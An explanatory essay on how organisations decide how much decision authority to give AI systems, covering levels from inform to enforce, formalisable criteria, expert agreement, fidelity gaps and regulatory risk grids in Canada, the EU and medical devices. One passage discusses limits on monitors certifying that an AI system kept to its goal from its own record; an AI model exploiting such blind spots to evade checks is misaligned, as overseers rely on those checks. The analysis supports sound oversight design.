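# Deciding how much authority to give an AI system: formalisable tasks, professional judgement and the stakes of error

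## Levels of authority and what makes a task formalisable

Hospitals, banks, engineering firms and public agencies use software in decisions that people once made alone. Some of this software only displays figures, some recommends an answer, some holds work back until a person has reviewed it, and some makes the final decision. An organisation that installs such a system has to decide how much authority to give it. One family of methods bases that choice on whether a computation can detect the system's errors or a professional's judgement is needed, and on how much harm an error would do. Engineers, administrative lawyers, makers of clinical software, business managers and people who govern AI agents (AI systems that take actions through other software) have each developed versions of this approach. No single framework is standard, and the versions differ in how many levels of authority they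 have and even in what the levels measure.

What these methods assign is *decision authority*: what a system's output can bring about without a new human decision in the case.

### Four levels

A hypothetical hospital prescribing system does four things when a doctor orders a drug. It displays the patient's latest kidney results, suggests a drug, holds any order that would combine two interacting drugs until the doctor overrides the hold, and blocks any dose above an absolute maximum. These functions represent four levels of authority, which differ in what happens when the doctor does nothing and when the doctor disagrees.

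| Level | In the prescribing system | If the doctor does nothing | If the doctor disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Displays kidney results | Nothing follows | There is no recommendation to reject |
| Advise | Suggests a drug | The suggestion lapses | The doctor orders something else |
| Gate | Holds an interacting pair | The order waits | The doctor overrides, and the order goes through |
| Enforce | Blocks a dose above the maximum | The order never reaches the pharmacy | The block stands; the doctor can contest the limit later |

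The main distinction is between advise and gate, and it depends on what happens if the doctor does nothing. An advisory system then has no effect, while a gate's finding stays in force. Gate and enforce both block the order if the doctor does nothing, but they differ in whether anyone can override the system. Inform and advise differ in whether the system has recommended an outcome. In practice the line between advise and gate can blur, because people tend to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny (automation bias), and a suggestion that nobody examines has more effect than the advisory level allows.

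The prescribing system here operates at all four levels at once, so it makes more sense to assign a level of authority to each function than to the whole system. Liu and Liu (2026) take the same view of clinical software in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. They propose five levels, from informational support to adaptive autonomous management, and apply them to each pairing of a task and an action within a given workflow. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides engineering work into "workflow units", each uniform enough for a single arrangement to suit the whole unit.

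Some firms already divide authority in this way. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, describes one organisation that used autonomous agents to reverse-engineer and modernise old software but left high-stakes architectural decisions to people. An interviewee from the car industry described low AI authority over whole-system architecture, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over restructuring code within a module. Such interviews show what firms do, but they are weak evidence on whether the division works.

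### Checkers and producers

When the prescribing system holds or blocks an order, it acts as a checker, testing an order the doctor made. Other systems are producers, whose own output may take effect. One example would be hospital software that renews repeat prescriptions. At the inform level, it lists the patients whose supply runs out this week. At the advise level, it drafts renewals, which lapse unless a doctor signs them. At the gate level, a renewal goes out unless an authorised person stops it. The word "gate" fits a producer less neatly, but the doctor's position is the same because the system's output stands until someone overrides it. At the enforce level, the renewal goes out and nobody in the clinic can stop it, though someone may correct it afterwards.

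An organisation can authorise a system to check work without authorising it to produce that work. For example, a hospital can let software block an overdose without letting it prescribe. Workflows often combine the two roles, with a checker testing what a producer has made. Tan points out that a deterministic checker can decide whether a piece of work meets a written property regardless of how the work was produced. An organisation can therefore pair an unreliable producer with a reliable checker, and has to decide how much authority to give each.

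The best-known older scale covers only producers, and software that stops a human's own order has no obvious place on it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out its ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate remote underwater vehicles. At level one the person does everything. At levels two to four the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time, which is the position of the renewal software at the gate level. From seven upward the computer acts first. It always reports to the person afterwards at seven, reports on request at eight, and reports at its own discretion at nine. At ten it acts without regard to the person.

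A single ladder also can't show that parts of the same decision may be automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the hospital, software may fetch the kidney results and calculate how fast the patient clears a drug without human help, leave the choice of drug to the doctor, and then send the signed order to the pharmacy automatically. Three of the four functions are highly automated, but no drug reaches the patient without a doctor's decision, so how much work the software does is a poor guide to its authority.

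### Permission and ability

A system's authority is what it may do, as distinct from what it can do. In *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for deploying AI agents, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) note that the same large language model can serve as a read-only assistant or as an agent with the right to change operational records. Testing the model cannot determine which role it should have. They require three things before deployment: demonstrated technical support for the authority granted, permission under law, contract and the organisation's own policy, and a decision by an accountable person to accept the remaining risk. An organisation may also authorise less than it could support, if a less independent system delivers the benefit at lower cost or exposure. Their worked example is a fictional bank, so they have not yet shown that the method improves real decisions, but the distinction between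 authority and capability does not depend on such evidence.

A system's authority can also change while its ability stays the same. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice in industrial settings, allows authority to narrow during an episode when the evidence degrades or the plant runs abnormally. A technically useful recommendation fails the authority check if it exceeds the system's role at that moment.

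*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI used to keep online services running, audited 22 systems built on language models. It sorted them by what each did in its evaluation rather than by the autonomy its designers intended. Fourteen were copilots, which advise while a person judges and acts. Six could investigate on their own but only read data. Two could change the running system, both within restricted sets of actions, and neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in live operation. These counts don't measure skill, because nobody tested what the other twenty could do with write access.

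### Formalisable tasks and professional judgement

A task is *formalisable* if someone can write what it requires as an explicit criterion that a computation can apply to each case. Tan gives the idea a precise form. The requirement, R, is the condition that the work must satisfy, usually stated in ordinary language. An approved formalisation, Ŝ, is a function that takes the inputs of a case (from the set I) and the output under test (from the set O) and returns 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable:

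Ŝ : I × O → {0, 1}

The organisation adopts Ŝ by a recorded approval, gives it a version number and declares its scope, which is the part of R that it covers. In the hospital, R might be "the dose is safe for this patient", and Ŝ might return 1 when an adult's order for paracetamol comes to no more than 4 grams a day. This scope covers gross overdoses in adults but not the patient whose liver cannot cope with 4 grams. The difference between what R means and what Ŝ checks is the *fidelity gap*, which remains even when a program applies Ŝ flawlessly.

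A *computable error* is one that a computation can detect by comparing the output with such a criterion or with a reference. If a doctor types 40 grams instead of 4, comparing the dose with the criterion detects the error. Software that misreads a patient's weight on a scanned form as 81 kilograms also makes a computable error if the ward's scales recorded 18, because that record serves as the reference.

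*Professional judgement* applies where there is no agreed explicit criterion, so competent experts may differ. Tan allows for requirements with no single true-or-false answer, where experts "may legitimately disagree" on whether an output meets them. Two good psychiatrists may start the same patient on different antidepressants, and no computation can show that either choice is wrong. A computation can still detect whether either psychiatrist has prescribed a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. Most judgement tasks contain formalisable parts like this allergy check.

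In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon called decisions "programmed" to the extent that they are routine and have a definite procedure, and "nonprogrammed" to the extent that they are "novel, unstructured and consequential". Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, renamed the two ends of this range *structured* and *unstructured* to emphasise the problem more than the computer. They also borrowed Simon's three phases of a decision: finding the problem, designing possible solutions, and choosing one.

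Their example of a fully structured decision is simple stock control, where demand, delivery times and costs are all known. A rule detects the problem (stock has fallen to the reorder point), a formula calculates how much to order, and the choice follows automatically. If one or two of these phases lack a rule, the decision is semi-structured, and they proposed that the computer solve the parts that have rules and the manager handle the rest. If all three lack a rule, they thought a system could only provide data and useful ways of displaying it, which is the inform level. That was a judgement about the computers of 1971. Current language models will recommend a course of action on almost any unstructured problem, so their role in these decisions is now limited mostly by what people permit them to do.

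Gorry and Morton thought the line between structured and unstructured decisions could move. Reordering stock had once taken a well-paid middle manager and considerable skill. By 1971 a formula did it better than most people for standard items, so the decision had become structured. They expected other decisions to follow. The line was also unclear. They listed job-shop scheduling (which job goes on which machine, and when) as unstructured because there was no good automatic process for it, but a few pages later named production scheduling as an area where system designers could already reach very good decisions. Whether a task is formalisable therefore depends on what people currently understand about it, and can change even when the task stays the same.

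### Stakes and the basic rule

Under Simon's definition, a decision can be nonprogrammed because nobody knows how to write the procedure, or because it matters so much that it deserves individual treatment. Gorry and Morton's examples show that a decision can have one of these properties without the other. They classed an oil company's choice of how to mix large tankers, small tankers and pipelines as structured because economic models largely determine the answer, although a great deal of money depends on it. They classed job-shop scheduling as unstructured, although it is everyday work on the factory floor.

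It is therefore cleaner to rate the *stakes* separately, by how severe, reversible and widespread the harm from an error would be. A bad drug suggestion affects one patient, and the doctor may catch it, whereas a wrong figure in the table of maximum doses affects every patient who needs that drug.

The more formalisable a task is, the more authority an AI system can have over it, up to a limit set by the stakes of error. *HAIF* (2026), which covers mixed teams of people and AI, is one of several published frameworks that present this rule as a table. In the prescribing system, comparing a dose with an absolute maximum is fully formalisable, so the software may enforce the maximum. The software can look up whether two drugs interact, but deciding whether a patient should take both anyway requires judgement, so the software holds the order and the doctor can release it. Choosing a drug is mostly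 a matter of judgement, so there the software only advises the doctor.

The stakes that limit a system's authority are those of its own errors. The risk that a doctor will prescribe a fatal overdose is a reason to give the software more authority, but software that blocks doses can also wrongly refuse one that the patient needed. A wrongful refusal of paracetamol does little harm, because hardly anyone has a reason to exceed the maximum. With opioids it can do a lot of harm, because patients who have built up tolerance may need doses that would kill someone else. Software can compare a dose with the maximum equally easily for both drugs, yet a hospital could reasonably enforce the limit for paracetamol and only gate it for opioids.

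The four levels rank only how much the software is permitted to do. Tan's categories include work that a program verifies, work that an authorised person accepts and work done without AI. Tan declines to rank these on a common scale of assurance because they guarantee different kinds of thing. A sound verifier guarantees that every output it accepts meets the written criterion, whereas a human sign-off guarantees only that an authorised person made the decision, not that the decision was correct. Moving a task down from enforce to advise reduces the software's authority, but whether it also reduces errors depends on how well the person decides.

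## Testing whether a decision can be written as a rule

A whole job is too large to call formalisable or not. A hospital pharmacist compares doses with limits, looks up interactions, telephones doctors about odd orders, and decides whether a dangerous combination is worth the risk for a particular patient. Smaller pieces of work have the same mixture of rules and judgement. In Tan's example of an engineering report, a program can compare each number with its source, but an engineer has to judge whether the report is complete and clear.

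### Splitting the work into decisions

In practice, Tan's workflow unit is a single decision, meaning one question about one kind of input, with one kind of answer. Each unit has a requirement R, any approved formalisation Ŝ, and a declared range of valid inputs. The range sets conditions on things such as units of measurement, where the data came from, and whether it is consistent with earlier work. The framework's guarantees hold only for inputs in that range. If a dose check receives a child's weight in pounds but treats it as kilograms, its arithmetic will be correct, but it will allow more than twice the right dose.

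*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a software-writing agent in a similar way. A program can check whether the code compiles for every output. Tests of the code's broader behaviour can usually cover only a sample of cases. Where people have not settled what the software is for, someone with the authority to decide has to do so. One agent can face all three situations in a single project.

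Splitting the work creates a risk that the pieces no longer add up to the whole. Tan therefore requires evidence of coverage, which can be written as

R ⇐ Ŝ₁ ∧ Ŝ₂ ∧ … ∧ Ŝₖ ∧ R_res

An output that meets every approved criterion and the remainder, R_res, must meet the whole requirement. The remainder is the part of the requirement that none of the criteria cover, and it normally goes to people.

Automating part of a decision can remove a check that the organisation didn't know it had. Suppose a hospital's software checks that a dose is below the maximum, that the patient has no recorded allergy to the drug, and that the drug doesn't interact with the patient's other medicines. The hospital then tells its pharmacists to stop repeating those checks and concentrate on whether the drug suits the illness. Nobody now checks whether the patient can swallow tablets. A pharmacist who read the whole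 order might well have noticed if the patient couldn't, although no procedure mentioned it. Tan calls this review narrowing, and writes that once reviewers look only at the part of the requirement explicitly left to them, anything that is in neither that part nor the software's criteria is "checked by no one".

Deciding whether the criteria cover a requirement means interpreting the requirement, so Tan doesn't expect a general proof of coverage. The evidence is mostly engineering review and a recorded approval. A simple way to start is to go through the requirement and write beside each clause the criterion that covers it or the name of the person responsible for it.

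### A criterion that experts apply the same way

Four questions then show whether a single decision is formalisable. Is there a written criterion? Do experts who apply it separately agree? Can a computer apply it? Does the record contain the facts needed to apply it? It makes sense to ask them in this order, because there is little point in programming a criterion that nobody has written down or that experts interpret differently.

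Many organisations fail at the first step, writing the rule down. "Query any unusual order" is a habit until someone writes down what counts as unusual. Tan counts a formalisation only if the organisation has approved it and has evidence that it fits the requirement, and counts a checking program only if it exists. If a checker could be written but hasn't been, the organisation records it as a target and can't use it to justify giving the AI system authority until it has been written.

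A written criterion may still leave most of the decision to the reader. The way to find out is to give the same cases to two or more experts, keep them apart, and compare their answers. Raw percentage agreement is a poor measure, because two people who both say yes most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the experts agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them chose each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

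Imagine that two pharmacists in each of two hospitals separately decide whether to release or hold the same 100 orders, with these results:

| | Both release | Both hold | They differ | p_o | p_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Second hospital | 78 | 2 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

In both hospitals, the two pharmacists agree on 80% of orders, and their disagreements split evenly, ten each way. In the first, each pharmacist therefore releases 50 orders and holds 50, so they would agree on 50% by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50). In the second, each releases 88 and holds 12, so they would agree on 79% by chance (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79). Of the 22 orders that at least one pharmacist in the second hospital wanted to hold, both wanted to hold only two, so a gate built on that criterion would be enforcing one pharmacist's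 opinion.

Real data show the same effect. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in Nature journals. A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The pairs agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa was only 0.28. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 80%, which is high because most of the criticisms were correct. On whether a criticism was significant, which had three possible answers, the pairs agreed 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31.

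Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that lopsided categories distort less. AC1 is 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance, which is surely the right order, because the scientists disagreed much more about significance. But the low kappa is still a useful warning when assigning authority. The rare answer is often the one that matters (the order to hold, the criticism to reject), and a high AC1 can come almost entirely from agreement on the easy majority of cases. Looking at the disputed cases themselves is safer than adopting a cut-off for either statistic.

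Disagreement may only mean that the criterion is badly worded, in which case the organisation can rewrite it and repeat the exercise. Sometimes, though, people disagree about the standard itself. Kim and colleagues cite two trials at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). A program could reproduce one committee's decisions, but it would have no agreed standard to apply.

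### Turning the criterion into code

Writing a program tests a criterion more strictly than asking experts to apply it, because the program must have an answer for every case, including those that people settle without noticing. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti showed this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit from a record of one car's driving, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported. The task looked ideal because both the speed and the limit were numbers and, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre pointed out, speeding is an offence of strict liability, so nobody has to establish what the driver knew or intended.

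For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The researchers told one group of programmers to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent, and the first group's programs issued far more tickets. A third group worked from a written specification, which reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

The programmers had no trouble comparing speed with the limit, but they differed over what counted as one offence. An officer with a speed gun takes a reading and perhaps stops the car, whereas a sensor keeps recording. The researchers, quoted in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), asked whether each reading should be a separate offence, whether a run of consecutive readings should be a single one, and whether the time spent speeding should affect its severity.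 With one reading a second, a car that stays just over the limit for ten minutes would get 600 tickets if each reading is an offence, but only one if consecutive readings are counted together.

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, the same four researchers later argued that the statute left this open because legislators wrote such laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion" (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). On their account, a program that enforces every breach departs from what the law meant in practice. Red-light cameras already build in some leniency, often a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and someone had to choose that figure.

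The programmers' lack of legal training might be to blame. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants separately turn sections of the Australian Copyright Act into code. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on exceptions to infringement, such as copying for research or study. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on the key terms, then separately coded different sections. The researchers measured how much the coders' terms and rules overlapped, as submitted and after a clean-up that made naming, tense and structure consistent.

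| Average overlap between coders | Terms as submitted | Terms after clean-up | Rules as submitted | Rules after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, working alone | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, after agreeing on terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

The zero overstates the disagreement, because "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or as two with the same effect, and the measure counts these as different. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition where another wrote eight. But the overlap in rules was still below 40% after the meeting and the clean-up, and some of the remaining differences concerned what the Act meant. There were three coders and the sections changed each week, so the exact figures are weak evidence. Still, it is plausible that people who agree on terms first write more similar code, and the written specification had the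 same effect in the speeding experiment.

Even when three coders write similar code, it may be wrong, because they can share a misreading of the statute, and under Australian law the courts decide what a statute means. Witt and colleagues therefore check the code twice, once against the conventions of the programming language and once against the legal meaning. They warn that tidying a rule to suit the programming language can change the rule's meaning. They resolved many difficulties, including vague words and overlapping sections, by consulting definitions and case law, but could not resolve in advance those that depended on facts nobody knows until a case arises.

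Tan's framework separates the fidelity gap, where the formalisation doesn't match the requirement, from programming mistakes, where the code doesn't implement the formalisation. A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out programming mistakes, but it can't generally close the fidelity gap when the requirement is in ordinary language. The regulation may be ambiguous, someone may copy a threshold wrongly, the scope may be narrower than anyone intended, or the text may omit a convention that every engineer knows, such as the load at which a limit applies. When an organisation approves a formalisation, it records a decision to rely on it but doesn't prove that it matches the requirement. Australia's Robodebt system, which raised hundreds of thousands of wrong welfare debts, had legal errors in its code.

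The gap can disappear where the requirement was already formal, as with a published data format. Changing a formalisation can easily reopen the gap, so Tan requires a new version and a fresh evaluation of every gate that depends on it.

### Facts missing from the record

A criterion can be clear, agreed and programmed, and still be useless if the checker lacks the facts needed to apply it. Li and colleagues state this as a proposition about whether a monitor can certify that an AI system has kept to its goal by reading only the system's own record, but the argument applies to any checker. If two cases leave identical records but require different verdicts, a checker that reads only the record must return the same verdict for both, and one will be wrong. Adding more checkers doesn't help if they all read the same record.

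Li and colleagues give the example of an entry in a paper's bibliography. It lists authors, a title, a journal and a year, and it looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so someone has to search the literature to check. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that, early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. They also describe a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication became public only after a university researcher alerted the media.

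The proposition rules out a checker that always gives the correct yes or no, but not one that estimates a probability or sometimes answers "cannot tell". In many workplaces, recording more information may be an easy remedy. For example, a blank allergy field may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. No program can tell which from the blank alone, but it could if the form had separate boxes for "none known" and "not asked".

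Railway signalling shows how much difference the record makes. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, extracted 147 rules from the specifications of the European train control system and found that a program could check 43 of them (29.3%) from a model of the track. One of their checks is that two transmitters in the same group on the track are at least 5 metres apart. Of the other 104 rules, 45 concerned the content of messages that the program would have had to decode, 30 how equipment on the train reacts, 19 operating procedures, and 10 the bit-by-bit encoding of messages.

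The 29.3% figure is the share of signalling rules that could be checked against the track model, which is smaller than the share that can be formalised. For example, a rule about the bits of a checksum is fully formal, but it fell outside the 43 because the track model doesn't contain those bits. A fuller decoder and a train simulator would make many more of the rules checkable without anyone rewriting them. Only the 19 operational rules look like they might need judgement, and some of those may only need different data.

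Lecomte and Germain also included a third verdict, "NONE", for rules that had nothing to apply to. When they ran 42 rules on a test track with planted errors, 28 passed, 7 failed and 7 returned "NONE". A system limited to pass and fail could have reported 35 passes, including 7 for rules that did not apply to the track.

### Language models as translators

Claude, a large language model, drafted the rules in the signalling project. At publication there were 82 rules, 22 from the official specifications and 60 from engineering practice. Some drafts were plausible but wrong. For instance, the model confused distances along one segment of track with distances along the whole line, and wrote distance rules that were too broad. It also produced a test scenario with valid syntax that would not load in the railway simulator. Software tools caught some of these mistakes and human reviewers caught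 others, but Lecomte and Germain have not published how often reviewers rejected a draft, so the project provides no error rate.

When a model drafts the rules, formalisation takes less work, which matters a great deal when a specification contains thousands of clauses. Organisations will find it worthwhile to write down criteria they would once have left out, and stronger models should make fewer mistakes. Drafting helps much less with the other questions. The model's drafts didn't change which 43 rules the track data could support, and a fluent draft can't show that experts agree on what a clause means. Tan treats drafting a formalisation as a separate workflow unit. A program can check that the draft's units are consistent or that a threshold matches its source table, but an authorised person has to accept that the draft represents the informal requirement.

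Language models may move the line further by applying criteria that nobody has translated. For example, "The abstract must not contradict the results" is an explicit criterion that no conventional program could apply to an arbitrary scientific paper, but a language model can, with some errors. Because the model sometimes accepts a violation, it is not a sound verifier in Tan's sense, and the reliability of its verdicts has to be measured.

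### Locatable errors and interpretation in peer review

Scientific peer review provides some of those measurements. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. The errors were objective and had a definite location: misreported citations, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as a contradiction between abstract and body. One of the reviewers was their own, Skepthical, which runs code, uses computer algebra and retrieves the cited papers.

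| Planted error | Best detection rate, astrophysics | Best detection rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% (Skepthical) | 60.0% (Claude Code) |
| Numbers | 91.1% (Claude Code) | 91.1% (Skepthical and GPT-5.5) |
| Mathematics | 75.6% (GPT-5.5) | 91.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| General | 82.2% (Skepthical) | 84.4% (Skepthical and GPT-5.5) |

The citation results fit the argument about missing facts. In astrophysics, no reviewer except Skepthical found more than 26.7% of the citation errors. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have fetched the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical's advantage disappeared, and Zubeldia and colleagues think this is partly because the models have already learned that literature. A model's memory therefore serves as an outside reference, but a poor one, because nobody can inspect it and it seems to cover some fields less well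 than others.

AI checkers could also be unreliable on formal subjects. When the leading systems reviewed clean copies of the papers, 30% of their mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of their general objections. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections, so its mistakes may have affected the first two figures. The benchmark left out novelty, significance and the adequacy of experiments, because they generally lack a clear right answer.

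*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared four review agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human reviewers on 72 data analyses by graduate students. About five fellow students had reviewed each project, and the course instructor had evaluated their comments. The agents reported many plausible technical errors that the human reviewers had missed. For example, one disease model counted recoveries instead of new infections, and some analyses of share prices assumed 365 trading days a year instead of about 252.

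All four agents missed 271 issues that the humans had raised. More than half concerned the argument (79) or the interpretation of results (77), while 60 concerned the presentation, 40 how to improve the model, and 15 knowledge of the subject. The division isn't clean, because the presentation group includes missing captions and reversed time axes, which have a definite location just as a bug does. Each agent could also make no more than 15 points, so some omissions may reflect priorities more than ability, and AI sorted the issues into themes.

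The ratings that Kim and colleagues collected don't support a simple division in which AI handles the checkable part of a task and people handle the interpretation. The three AI reviewers in their study did worse on correctness, the more factual measure, with 82% to 86% of their criticisms correct, against 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. They did better on significance, which calls for more judgement. Scientists rated their correct criticisms at 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 1.39 for the best human. Newer models have since replaced all three AI models.

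Formalisability depends on whether errors can be detected in the individual case, so a decision can need professional judgement even if an AI system is good at it. The scientists' average ratings favoured the AI reviewers on significance, but any two scientists gave the same rating only about 60% of the time, so nobody could compute whether the AI had misjudged the significance of a single criticism.

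### Measurable stand-ins

When a team wrongly passes these tests, it has usually changed the requirement. It can't write a criterion for what it wants, so it writes one for something related that it can measure, and after a while it forgets the difference. This has happened in research on AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues complain that most earlier researchers evaluated AI reviewers by whether their scores or accept-or-reject verdicts matched those of human reviewers. Two reviews can reach the same verdict while finding entirely different problems, and the NeurIPS trials suggest that human verdicts are an unstable target anyway. In legal coding, agreement between coders could replace legal accuracy just as easily.

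A criterion may be only a stand-in for the real requirement if the verdict changes when something irrelevant changes. For example, if a program issues a ticket for every reading above the speed limit, doubling the sensor's sampling rate doubles the number of offences, even though the car was driven the same way. Another sign is that the criterion is labelled as if it were the requirement, as when "dose below the maximum" appears on the screen as "dose safe" and users can no longer see what was checked. Two other bad signs are that the best reason anyone can give for the criterion is that the data was already there, and that a check reports a pass when it had nothing to examine.

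The most direct sign is an accepted case that an expert would reject. Tan defines a quantity for this, the probability that an accepted output meets the formalisation but not the requirement:

γ = P(Ŝ ∧ ¬R | accepted)

If pharmacists re-examine 200 randomly chosen orders that a dose check accepted, they might find that 6 were within the limit but unsafe for the patient. The estimate of γ would then be 3%. This estimate requires the pharmacists to agree on which orders were unsafe. If they can't, γ has no definite value, and the decision has already failed the test of separate agreement.

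## Rating the stakes of an error

If 3% of the orders that a dose check accepts are unsafe, the hospital still has to find out what those orders do to patients. It might tolerate that rate if the unsafe orders caused a mild rash, but not if they caused liver failure. A rating of the stakes should cover the severity, reversibility and reach of the harm, how fast it happens, and whether the person harmed can notice the error and contest it.

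The faster an error causes harm, the less time people have to catch and stop it. If software wrongly renews a repeat prescription, the pharmacist or the patient may have days to spot the mistake, but an infusion pump can deliver a wrong dose in minutes. Some errors are also easier to notice than others. When an agency refuses a benefit claim, the applicant gets a letter and can appeal, whereas a job applicant whom software ranks 300th out of 500 may never learn of the ranking. Few people complain about a payment they should not have received, so an organisation that relies on complaints will mostly find errors that went against people.

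### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian federal departments to rate a system before they use it to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. The directive was amended in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments fill in a questionnaire, the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. The descriptions below come from the draft amendments in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

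| Level | Score | Likely impact of the decision | Who decides | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief, easily reversible | The system may decide, and people can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | The system may decide, and people can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head |
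| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

The Directive's 2023 text also required a human to make the final decision at Level III and above, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still gives this as the rule. A system that produces decisions can therefore have gate authority, meaning its output stands unless someone overrides it, at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV it can only inform or advise.

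The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that ranks employment insurance claims for officers to recalculate. The model makes no final decision, but if it ranks a claim wrongly, the claimant may wait longer for a correction.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the questions. Departments rate how reversible the effects are, how long they could last, and how serious they could be for people's rights, dignity, health and finances. They measure reach by the proportion of clients to whom they will apply the system. A proportion is a poor measure of reach, because a system applied to all 200 clients of a small programme gets the top answer, while one applied to 20% of five million people gets the lowest.

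### The medical-device grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a simpler scheme for medical software in 2014 and supplemented it in 2025 with guidance on software-specific risk. The scheme assigns software a category, up to IV, based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and what clinicians use the output for.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
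|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" management if, for example, it triages patients or detects early signs of disease that doctors then follow up. "Informs" is broader here than the "inform" level of authority, because it includes setting out treatment options.

The same program can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE-AD, a group of AI agents that reads years of clinical notes and estimates a patient's risk of Alzheimer's disease. If Alzheimer's counts as a serious condition, such a tool would be in Category I when it adds background to a consultation, Category II when doctors use it to decide whom to send for tests, and Category III when its output is the diagnosis.

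The grid therefore already includes a rough measure of authority. This is reasonable for a regulator assessing a product with a fixed purpose, but a hospital that used the category to decide how much authority to grant would be reasoning in a circle. The hospital can avoid this by first rating the harm an uncaught error would cause if the output took effect.

The grid also gives the same category to software that informs care for a critical condition and to software that treats a trivial one. I expect the first to be more dangerous than its category suggests wherever busy clinicians accept information without checking it.

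### Exemptions for simple tasks

The EU's AI Act begins with a list of uses, in its Annex III, that are high-risk by default. They include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems have extra duties, including human oversight under Article 14. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and one of four conditions holds:

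- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing files.

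A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and shortlists ten candidates. The manager glances at the shortlist and invites all ten to interview, so the tool has in effect rejected the other 490. Scoring people's suitability for a job is profiling, so the tool's maker cannot rely on the exemption for preparatory work, even though a manager sends the invitations.

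Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for these systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed that providers relying on Article 6(3) no longer have to register their systems, though they would still have to document why the exemption applies.

Canada does not require departments to rate the stakes of error for some simple automated tasks. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive does not cover systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18.

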